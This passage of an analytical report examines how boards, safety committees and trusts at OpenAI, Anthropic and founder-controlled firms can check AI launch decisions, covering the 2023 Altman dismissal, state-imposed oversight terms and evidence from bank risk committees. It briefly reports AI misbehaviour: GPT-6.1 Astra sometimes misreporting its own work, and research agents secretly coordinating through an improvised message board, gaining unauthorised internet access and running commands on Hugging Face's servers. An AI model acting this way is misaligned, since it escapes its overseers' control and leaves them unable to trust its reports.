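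- They can stay in office, and keep the decision in force, when staff, investors and the chief executive react.

If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

How long the board has to act before a launch depends heavily on when somebody tells it about a risk. With GPT-6 Astra, directors would have had almost four weeks to study the evidence and vote if they had heard about OpenAI's first cyber warning at once, but two days if they had first heard when OpenAI confirmed the rating.

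### OpenAI's reversal right in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI set out the board's power over safety decisions in the first version of its safety framework, published on 18 December 2023. The announcement, which *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023) reproduces, made leadership the decision-maker but added that the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". That headline and Thorbecke's, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, could both mislead, because a veto normally stops something before it happens, and OpenAI could launch a model without a board vote.

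OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the board the right to reverse decisions. That right probably added little to the board's legal powers, since directors of an American corporation can already overrule its executives. OpenAI's promises in the framework about what directors would see were more useful, but it dropped several of them from the April 2025 version.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
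|---|---|---|
| Role of the chief executive or a delegate | "Default decision-maker on all decisions" | Makes "all final decisions" |
| Board's power over a decision | Can reverse it or require a different course | The same |
| Information for directors | Monthly reports, and other documents without having to ask | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports |
| Appointments to the advisory group | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints |
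| Standard for releasing a model | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Both versions contain the same sentence letting the board overturn a decision. Replacing "default" with "final" makes the chief executive sound more powerful but changes little while that sentence remains.

The change in the information promised to directors matters more. In 2023, the chair of the advisory group was to share each case with the board when forwarding it to leadership, so directors could have read the recommendation before the chief executive acted on it. Under the 2025 version, the committee can ask for any information, but it has to know about a case before it can ask. OpenAI may still send directors the same documents, though it no longer promises to in its framework, and a specialised committee may read them more carefully than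 a full board would.

The new release standard also makes a reversal harder to justify. Under the 2023 rule, a director with no technical training could object that a model rated "high" after safeguards was not eligible for release. Staff used judgment to set the rating, but the rule itself was clear. A director who objects today has to argue that the safeguards are insufficient, against a chief executive and specialists who may have concluded otherwise.

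Neither version has a deadline for the board's review or a way to pause a launch while directors consider it. OpenAI worked through two hypothetical cases in 2023, and in both the board let management's decision stand.

OpenAI's board does not appear to have publicly reversed a go/no-go decision under either version. The nearest actions on record are a committee's requests for delays, which are different from the full board overturning a chief executive's decision. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

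The lack of public reversals has several possible explanations. The board may have agreed with every release, or management may have changed its plans after directors objected in private. The directors may also have disagreed with a release but thought reversing it was too risky, and the events of 2023 gave them reason to think so.

### The board and its case against Altman

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year. Three of the remaining six worked at the company: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The independent directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, so investors had no vote on who served on it.

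Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he considered it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After the three departures, he and the independent directors had four votes out of six. Replacing any one of them with an ally of Altman would have produced a tie. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, he and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever supported the idea at one point.

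The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

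The memo had serious gaps because Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. He testified that it "didn't occur" to him to do so. He relied on Murati, who later supported part of his account when she testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

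### The disputed safety approvals

Some of the directors' complaints concerned safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that checked models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

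Microsoft also tested GPT-4 with users in India before the joint group had approved the test. Windows Central reports that an independent director learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting with Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later testified that the test carried little risk but that the precedent mattered.

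McCauley also complained that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT (Drecksler, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*). Toner has said directors learned of the launch from Twitter. Executives may have seen no need to consult the board, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular.

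Another dispute was over whether a model needed a review at all. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the Deployment Safety Board. According to AI Directory, she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

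If these accounts are right, the power to reverse decisions would not have helped the directors much. They heard about the India test and ChatGPT too late, and they had false information about the GPT-4 enhancements. To correct a chief executive's bad judgment, a board has to know about the decision and see the evidence. It also needs someone who can tell when a safety claim sounds wrong. The directors had spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add, according to TBPN Digest (2025), though this is an automated summary and so a weak source.

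### From 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

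Senior executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think these qualified. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

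That weekend, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Dario Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea and remembered the other directors being more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America).

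On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

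Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year.

The number of signatures overstates how many people trusted Altman. Some signed to protect their shares or their jobs. Campbell signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, each employee also had reason to expect the others to leave, and few would want to stay behind.

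Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former Twitter executive, became chair of a new three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, leaving D'Angelo as the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

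OpenAI published the board's right to reverse decisions 27 days after this agreement, so the crisis tested the board's power to remove a chief executive rather than this right. The directors had not tried to overturn a particular launch while keeping Altman in his job, and nobody knows how he or the staff would have responded if they had.

### The review and the later testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the directors and Altman. They found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024).

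The lawyers criticised the directors for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. But the review also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, and Taylor told reporters that it had acted in good faith. The review concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is limited, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to.

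OpenAI released only a summary of the review, according to OODA Loop (2024), so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the disputed approvals. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board through the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

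There is no good evidence that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model when they dismissed Altman. Toner, one of the directors, said in December 2023 that the dismissal was not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

But the finding can be read too broadly, because the disputed approvals were part of the reason the directors stopped trusting Altman. A board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Toner testified that there was no single cause but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified that directors were increasingly unsure whether they had meaningful oversight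 of the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled them. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original purpose as a nonprofit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The testimony was sworn, which gives it more weight than anonymous press accounts, but several witnesses had lost a struggle with Altman and were recalling events from more than two years earlier.

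### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

One reading of the crisis is that no board can restrain a chief executive backed by staff and investors. OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal protection because no shareholder could vote them out, yet three of the four gave up their seats within days. They could fire Altman but couldn't stop employees from leaving, and an AI company is worth very little without its researchers. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible by offering to hire them all.

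The other reading is that this board lost through its own mistakes. It accused Altman of lacking candour but would not explain what he had done, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. It had no interim chief executive who would stand by the decision. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, reportedly said he might leave if the directors did not give him their reasons in writing. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

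These readings overlap, because the directors had a reason for preparing so little. If they had consulted Microsoft, questioned more witnesses or approached possible successors, Altman might have found out and organised his supporters before the vote. A board takes the same risk whenever it prepares to remove a chief executive with that much support.

This explains their secrecy before the dismissal better than their silence afterwards. Altman knew about his dismissal by Friday afternoon, so the directors could then have described at least the India test and the GPT-4 approvals. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. Staying silent was probably their most damaging mistake, because it let Altman's allies give employees the only detailed account of what had happened.

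The board's mistakes explain why it lost so quickly and completely, but they don't show that a competent board would have won. A full explanation might have persuaded some employees, but it would not have rescued the share sale or made Microsoft withdraw its offer. Boards can remove powerful chief executives who have lost their supporters. Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. A board trying to prevent an AI disaster would have to act before the disaster had turned anyone against the chief executive.

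A reversal should provoke less resistance than a dismissal, since the chief executive keeps the job and the company can release the model later. But directors who remember 2023 may still hesitate. Suppose they think reversing a launch would prevent 10 units of harm, but see a 40% chance that the chief executive would threaten to leave, win the confrontation, release the model anyway and get a more compliant board. The expected benefit of reversing is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, and the expected loss is 0.4 times the value of keeping an independent board. Reversing is worthwhile only if they value that independence at less than 15 units. Conscientious directors may value it much more highly, and so keep saving the power for a more serious case.

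Preparation could lower that 40%. A board could identify a successor in advance, arrange for safety staff to report to it directly, and decide how much of the evidence it would publish after a reversal. It could also tell investors beforehand that it expects to reverse some launch decisions, so that the first reversal does not look like a crisis. The only one of these steps in OpenAI's published frameworks is regular reports from the preparedness team, which appear only in the 2023 version.

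OpenAI's legal structure has changed since the crisis. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but notes that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. The financial pressure on directors has also grown. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. At companies whose founders control the shareholder vote, directors who reverse a decision may also have to worry that the chief executive will replace them.

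## Board safety committees and trusts that can delay a launch

A board that is reluctant to overrule its chief executive can give the task to a smaller group. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop or delay a particular model without removing the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly has power over who sits on the board, so its effect on a particular launch is much less direct.

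### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI's board set up the committee in late May 2024, six months after dismissing and reinstating Sam Altman. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* listed the committee's leaders as Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, and directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so Altman was helping to review a system in which he made the final decisions. That summer OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to the committee.

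In September 2024, the review led to what OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called an "independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and Taylor were no longer listed. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI launched that month.

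OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launches. The committee may have approved the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published seven months later, but that document does not give the committee a vote on changes to the framework.

### What California and Delaware required

The committee's powers became commitments to California and Delaware in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's nonprofit parent wanted assurance that the two states would not object to the change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a year of review, both states accepted a plan that kept the nonprofit,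 now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware obtained the same term. The thresholds cover only a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that misreported its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, could stay below all of them. The committee could still block its release. Kolter said in an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which include harm to the mental health of people who use chatbots.

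The states also barred the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. On these questions, directors can consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. A director could still argue that a launch served the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival, or by paying for safety research.

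One of California's terms may give the committee more than the power to halt a release. It required the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A release that needs approval has to wait until the committee agrees, rather than going ahead unless the committee objects. If the committee has this right over every launch, Altman does not have final authority over releases, even though the *Preparedness Framework* gives it to him.

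OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell how far the right extends. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

### Who can enforce the terms

If the company ignored the committee, the foundation could rely on the contract or replace the company's directors, since it alone appoints them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also step in. California can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that tracks OpenAI's compliance with the terms, quotes Jennings as saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

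Employees, customers and members of the public are not parties to the California memorandum, so a researcher who believed the company had bypassed the committee would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act.

The attorneys general can protect the committee's power more easily than they can make the committee use it. California has no vote on any particular release, and the memorandum does not require the committee to report the models it lets through. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, or more often if needed, but a launch can take much less than a quarter, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

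OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not explicitly require the state's permission. California could still object, because OpenAI agreed that the committee would keep its halt power, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

### The overlapping boards and Paul Christiano's appointment

The committee belongs to the foundation, but most of its members are also directors of the company. When Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also on the company's board. Altman and the two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

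On safety questions, this overlap creates less legal conflict than it seems, because directors must put the mission first on either board. The practical conflict is harder to remove. The same people approve the company's business plans and then decide, as committee members, whether to delay a launch those plans depend on. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

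The states required the committee's chair, Kolter, to stay off the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with any extra information they get about safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its directors, and this access should make it harder to launch a product without telling Kolter. But most of what the directors know comes from management, so he may still miss a problem that management has missed or left out.

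In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on testing frontier models. Because of his new position, he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

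California and Delaware had given OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only the foundation. Christiano appears to meet this requirement. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's summary of its own terms has no such wording.

If the four earlier members have all stayed, two of the committee's five members, Kolter and Christiano, now serve only the foundation. They would need one more vote to halt a launch if the committee decides by majority. Christiano's technical knowledge may matter more than his vote, because Kolter had been the committee's only AI researcher and now has a colleague who can also question the company's test results.

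### What OpenAI's committee is known to have done

When the states approved the restructuring, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is partial evidence against this. He said that, besides the two delays it had formally requested, the committee had often asked for more data before a "final review", which also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

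The reference to a final review suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, which would give it more influence than the *Preparedness Framework* implies. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and outsiders cannot assess the delays without more detail about which models it delayed, for how long and why. Management was willing to accept those requests, but this is little evidence of what would happen if Altman strongly objected to one.

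There is no public evidence that the committee ordered or requested any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026. OpenAI described its August training pause in two detailed posts, including *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but neither mentions the committee. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but that investigation began after the harm was done. It is also unknown whether the committee approved the release of GPT-6 Astra or asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1.

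The breach showed that a power to halt releases does not cover models used only internally. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also oversees model development, though, and could have demanded tighter controls on internal testing if it had known they were needed.

Staff had several warnings. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests within days. On 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

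OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time. The company says even the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but has not publicly given the committee a part in either decision.

Part-time directors can't find such warnings in a large company without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The campaign was critical of the restructuring from the start, but OpenAI could easily answer this complaint by describing the committee's staff.

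The foundation has a strong claim to more help if it wants it. Under California's terms, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides how much if they disagree. However, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to exclude oversight, but he gave no sign in that answer of planning to hire a large team for the committee.

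### Anthropic's committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that, according to Sharma's account of the company's 2026 prospectus, helps oversee the safety and security of its models. Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The prospectus does not appear to give the committee the power to impose any of these measures. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions.

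The Long-Term Benefit Trust has much clearer powers, but they mostly concern who sits on the board. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes control the other three seats. Sharma adds that one of the trust's four seats has additional approval requirements. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

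Suppose the trustees believe a model is too dangerous, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The trustees would have to persuade the board to intervene, or replace some of the directors and hope the new ones would. If the other three directors supported the launch, all four of the trust's appointees would have to vote against it. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, there would be only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four would. These directors also owe the company the same duties as the other directors do, and they do not take orders from the trustees.

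The power to choose directors may have more effect before a dispute begins. A chief executive who knows that the trustees can replace most of the board has a reason to avoid decisions they would consider reckless. The trust can also choose directors who understand AI and are willing to ask difficult questions, which could improve many decisions without the trust intervening in any of them. Both effects depend on the trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees.

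The trust has direct power over a particular decision only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role in it. Otherwise it learns of the decision afterwards, though it can request an external review.

Such a review could help trustees who can't assess the technical evidence themselves, but it may come too late to stop a launch. The trustees could still use it to press for changes in the next Risk Report, or to judge whether the directors are supervising management properly.

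The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Neither the trust nor the safety and risk committee is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's two delays in November 2026, and it is not publicly known whether either body asked for them.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic included the trust agreement in its share-offering documents. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power of a defined group of shares. They can combine their holdings, but they must have held that much continuously for at least a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' special class of share.

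Few investors could meet this condition alone. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, a tenth of the company would have cost about $175 billion. The actual cost would depend on which shares count, but it would still be very large. Investors who first bought shares at the listing in November 2026 would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue.

The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% condition. If management obstructed the trust, the trustees could go to court. But if the trustees neglected their own duties, the main parties able to sue would be the company and the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check. A high threshold does protect the trust from lawsuits by small investors who want it to put profit first. The condition applies only to enforcing this agreement, so shareholders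 keep their other legal remedies.

### Whether risk committees reduce losses at banks

Banks have long had board risk committees and senior risk officers, and researchers can measure the banks' losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies. Their measures included whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

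Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets the next year.

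Who the risk officer reports to may matter too. In a 2012 study, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns during the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This supports letting an AI company's safety staff report concerns directly to a board committee.

But cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, so the officers may not have caused the difference. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 2% in a crisis, while the other half are aggressive and lose 10%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the aggressive ones have a powerful risk officer, banks with one will lose an average of 3.6% and banks without one 8.4%, even if the officers have no effect.

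Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks. The method can't separate the effects of changes that happen together, such as when a new chief executive strengthens the risk department and sells the bank's riskiest assets in the same year.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. They found no measurable causal effect on risk from either the committees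 or the officers.

René Stulz and colleagues likewise found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021) that creating a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because its purpose is to help a bank take the right amount of risk, which doesn't always mean taking less.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, while the law mainly required banks to create the position and the committee. A bank could comply by appointing someone the other executives ignored. The results are therefore a reason to judge the committees at OpenAI and Anthropic by their information, staff and influence over management, and to give them little credit for merely existing.

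The comparison may also underestimate what OpenAI's committee could achieve. Bank risk committees usually review policies and overall limits, whereas OpenAI's can stop a single product. None of these studies tested a committee that used such a power against the chief executive's wishes.

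## Founder voting control and what it does to board checks

Directors who halt a launch against the chief executive's wishes also need to keep their seats afterwards. In an ordinary public company they usually can, because shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive has few votes. If the chief executive personally holds most of the votes, the directors may still have the legal right to fire the chief executive, but the chief executive can vote them out and elect new directors who reverse the decision.

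Mark Zuckerberg has voting control at Meta, and Elon Musk has it at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. At Alphabet, two founders who no longer run the company have voting control. Anthropic's founders share power over the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How a small stake becomes a majority of votes

Founders usually keep control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary shares. Suppose a founder owns a fraction a of all a company's shares. Each of the founder's shares has ten votes, and everybody else's have one. The founder's share of the votes is then

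10a / (10a + 1 − a).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. A founder who owns a fraction a of the shares has a majority when 10a > 1 − a, which means owning more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%, so a founder with 10% can outvote the holders of the other 90%.

The formula is only approximate for real companies, because other insiders may also hold super-voting shares and the founder may hold some ordinary ones. A founder can lose control by selling shares, giving them away or letting the company issue new ones, each of which reduces a. Founders who want to do these things therefore often look for a kind of share that separates votes from ownership altogether.

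### Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60.6% of Meta's votes and 13.4% of its shares (Gerut, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). He is chairman and chief executive, so he leads the board that is supposed to oversee him. The board's risk and strategy committee oversees "core strategic business risks and opportunities", according to Meta (2026). Its members could object to a dangerous model, but they depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats.

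Shareholders have tried to change this. The proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* would end the extra votes, to which it attributes "a pattern of governance failures". Similar proposals have failed for years because Zuckerberg can defeat them alone. A 2019 proposal for an independent chair also failed, although about two thirds of outside shareholders reportedly supported it.

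The attendance figures for Meta's 2026 annual meeting, reproduced by Webull, show how little outside shareholders can do. Holders of 1.758 billion ordinary shares and 342 million ten-vote shares took part. The ten-vote shares carried 3.42 billion votes, or 66% of the total. If every ordinary share had been voted for a proposal and every ten-vote share against it, it would have lost by 66% to 34%.

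One proposal that year, on data protection and generative AI chatbots, got only 21.3% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. But if all the ten-vote shares opposed it and nearly everyone present voted, about 63% of the ordinary shares must have supported it (21.3 ÷ 33.9). Nobody outside Meta can confirm this, because the company doesn't separate the results by type of share. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta* contains a proposal asking it to start doing so in 2027.

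In October 2026, Meta announced a new Class C share, which Barrett (2026), in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California*, describes as non-voting. Meta needed outside money for AI, and Zuckerberg wanted to fund his philanthropy and prepare for a possible California wealth tax without losing control. Gerut reports that under the old arrangement, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. By selling Class C shares, it can now raise money without reducing his share of the votes.

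Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they already own. If the new shares have the same claim on profits as the old ones, Zuckerberg could in principle sell all his Class C shares and keep 60.6% of the votes while owning about 6.7% of the company.

Directors did bargain over the plan for months, sometimes contentiously, and members of the board committee handling the negotiations discussed resigning if they couldn't reach an agreement. Resignation is one of the few threats left to directors who can't win a vote. Resigning could also work against a dangerous launch if the directors explained publicly why they were leaving, but they would lose access to information, and Zuckerberg could choose their replacements.

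Courts can also restrain a controlling founder. In 2016, Facebook (now Meta) won shareholder approval for a plan that would have let Zuckerberg keep control while giving away most of his shares (Griffith, 2016, *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg's Three-Class Share Structure*). Other shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, just before the trial.

### Alphabet's founders and its chief executive

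Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of its votes in early 2025, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive jobs in December 2019 but stayed on the board.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has very few votes, so Alphabet's board could dismiss him if Page and Brin agreed. The head of Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet's management. A safety objection from DeepMind could therefore go to Pichai, then to the board, and then to Page and Brin, whom the other shareholders cannot outvote.

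Alphabet's chief executive faces a stronger check than Meta's, because someone else can remove him. Whether that makes releases safer depends on what Page and Brin want, since a founder outside management can push a cautious chief executive to move faster as easily as slow down a hasty one. In February 2025, Brin urged staff working on Google's Gemini models to work longer hours to win the race to artificial general intelligence, according to the New York Times.

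### Musk's protection from dismissal at SpaceX

Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of SpaceX. When the company filed to list its shares in May 2026, he held 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026).

Class B holders alone elect a majority of SpaceX's board, according to the company's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*. Musk would therefore still choose most of the directors if his share of all votes fell below half, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes.

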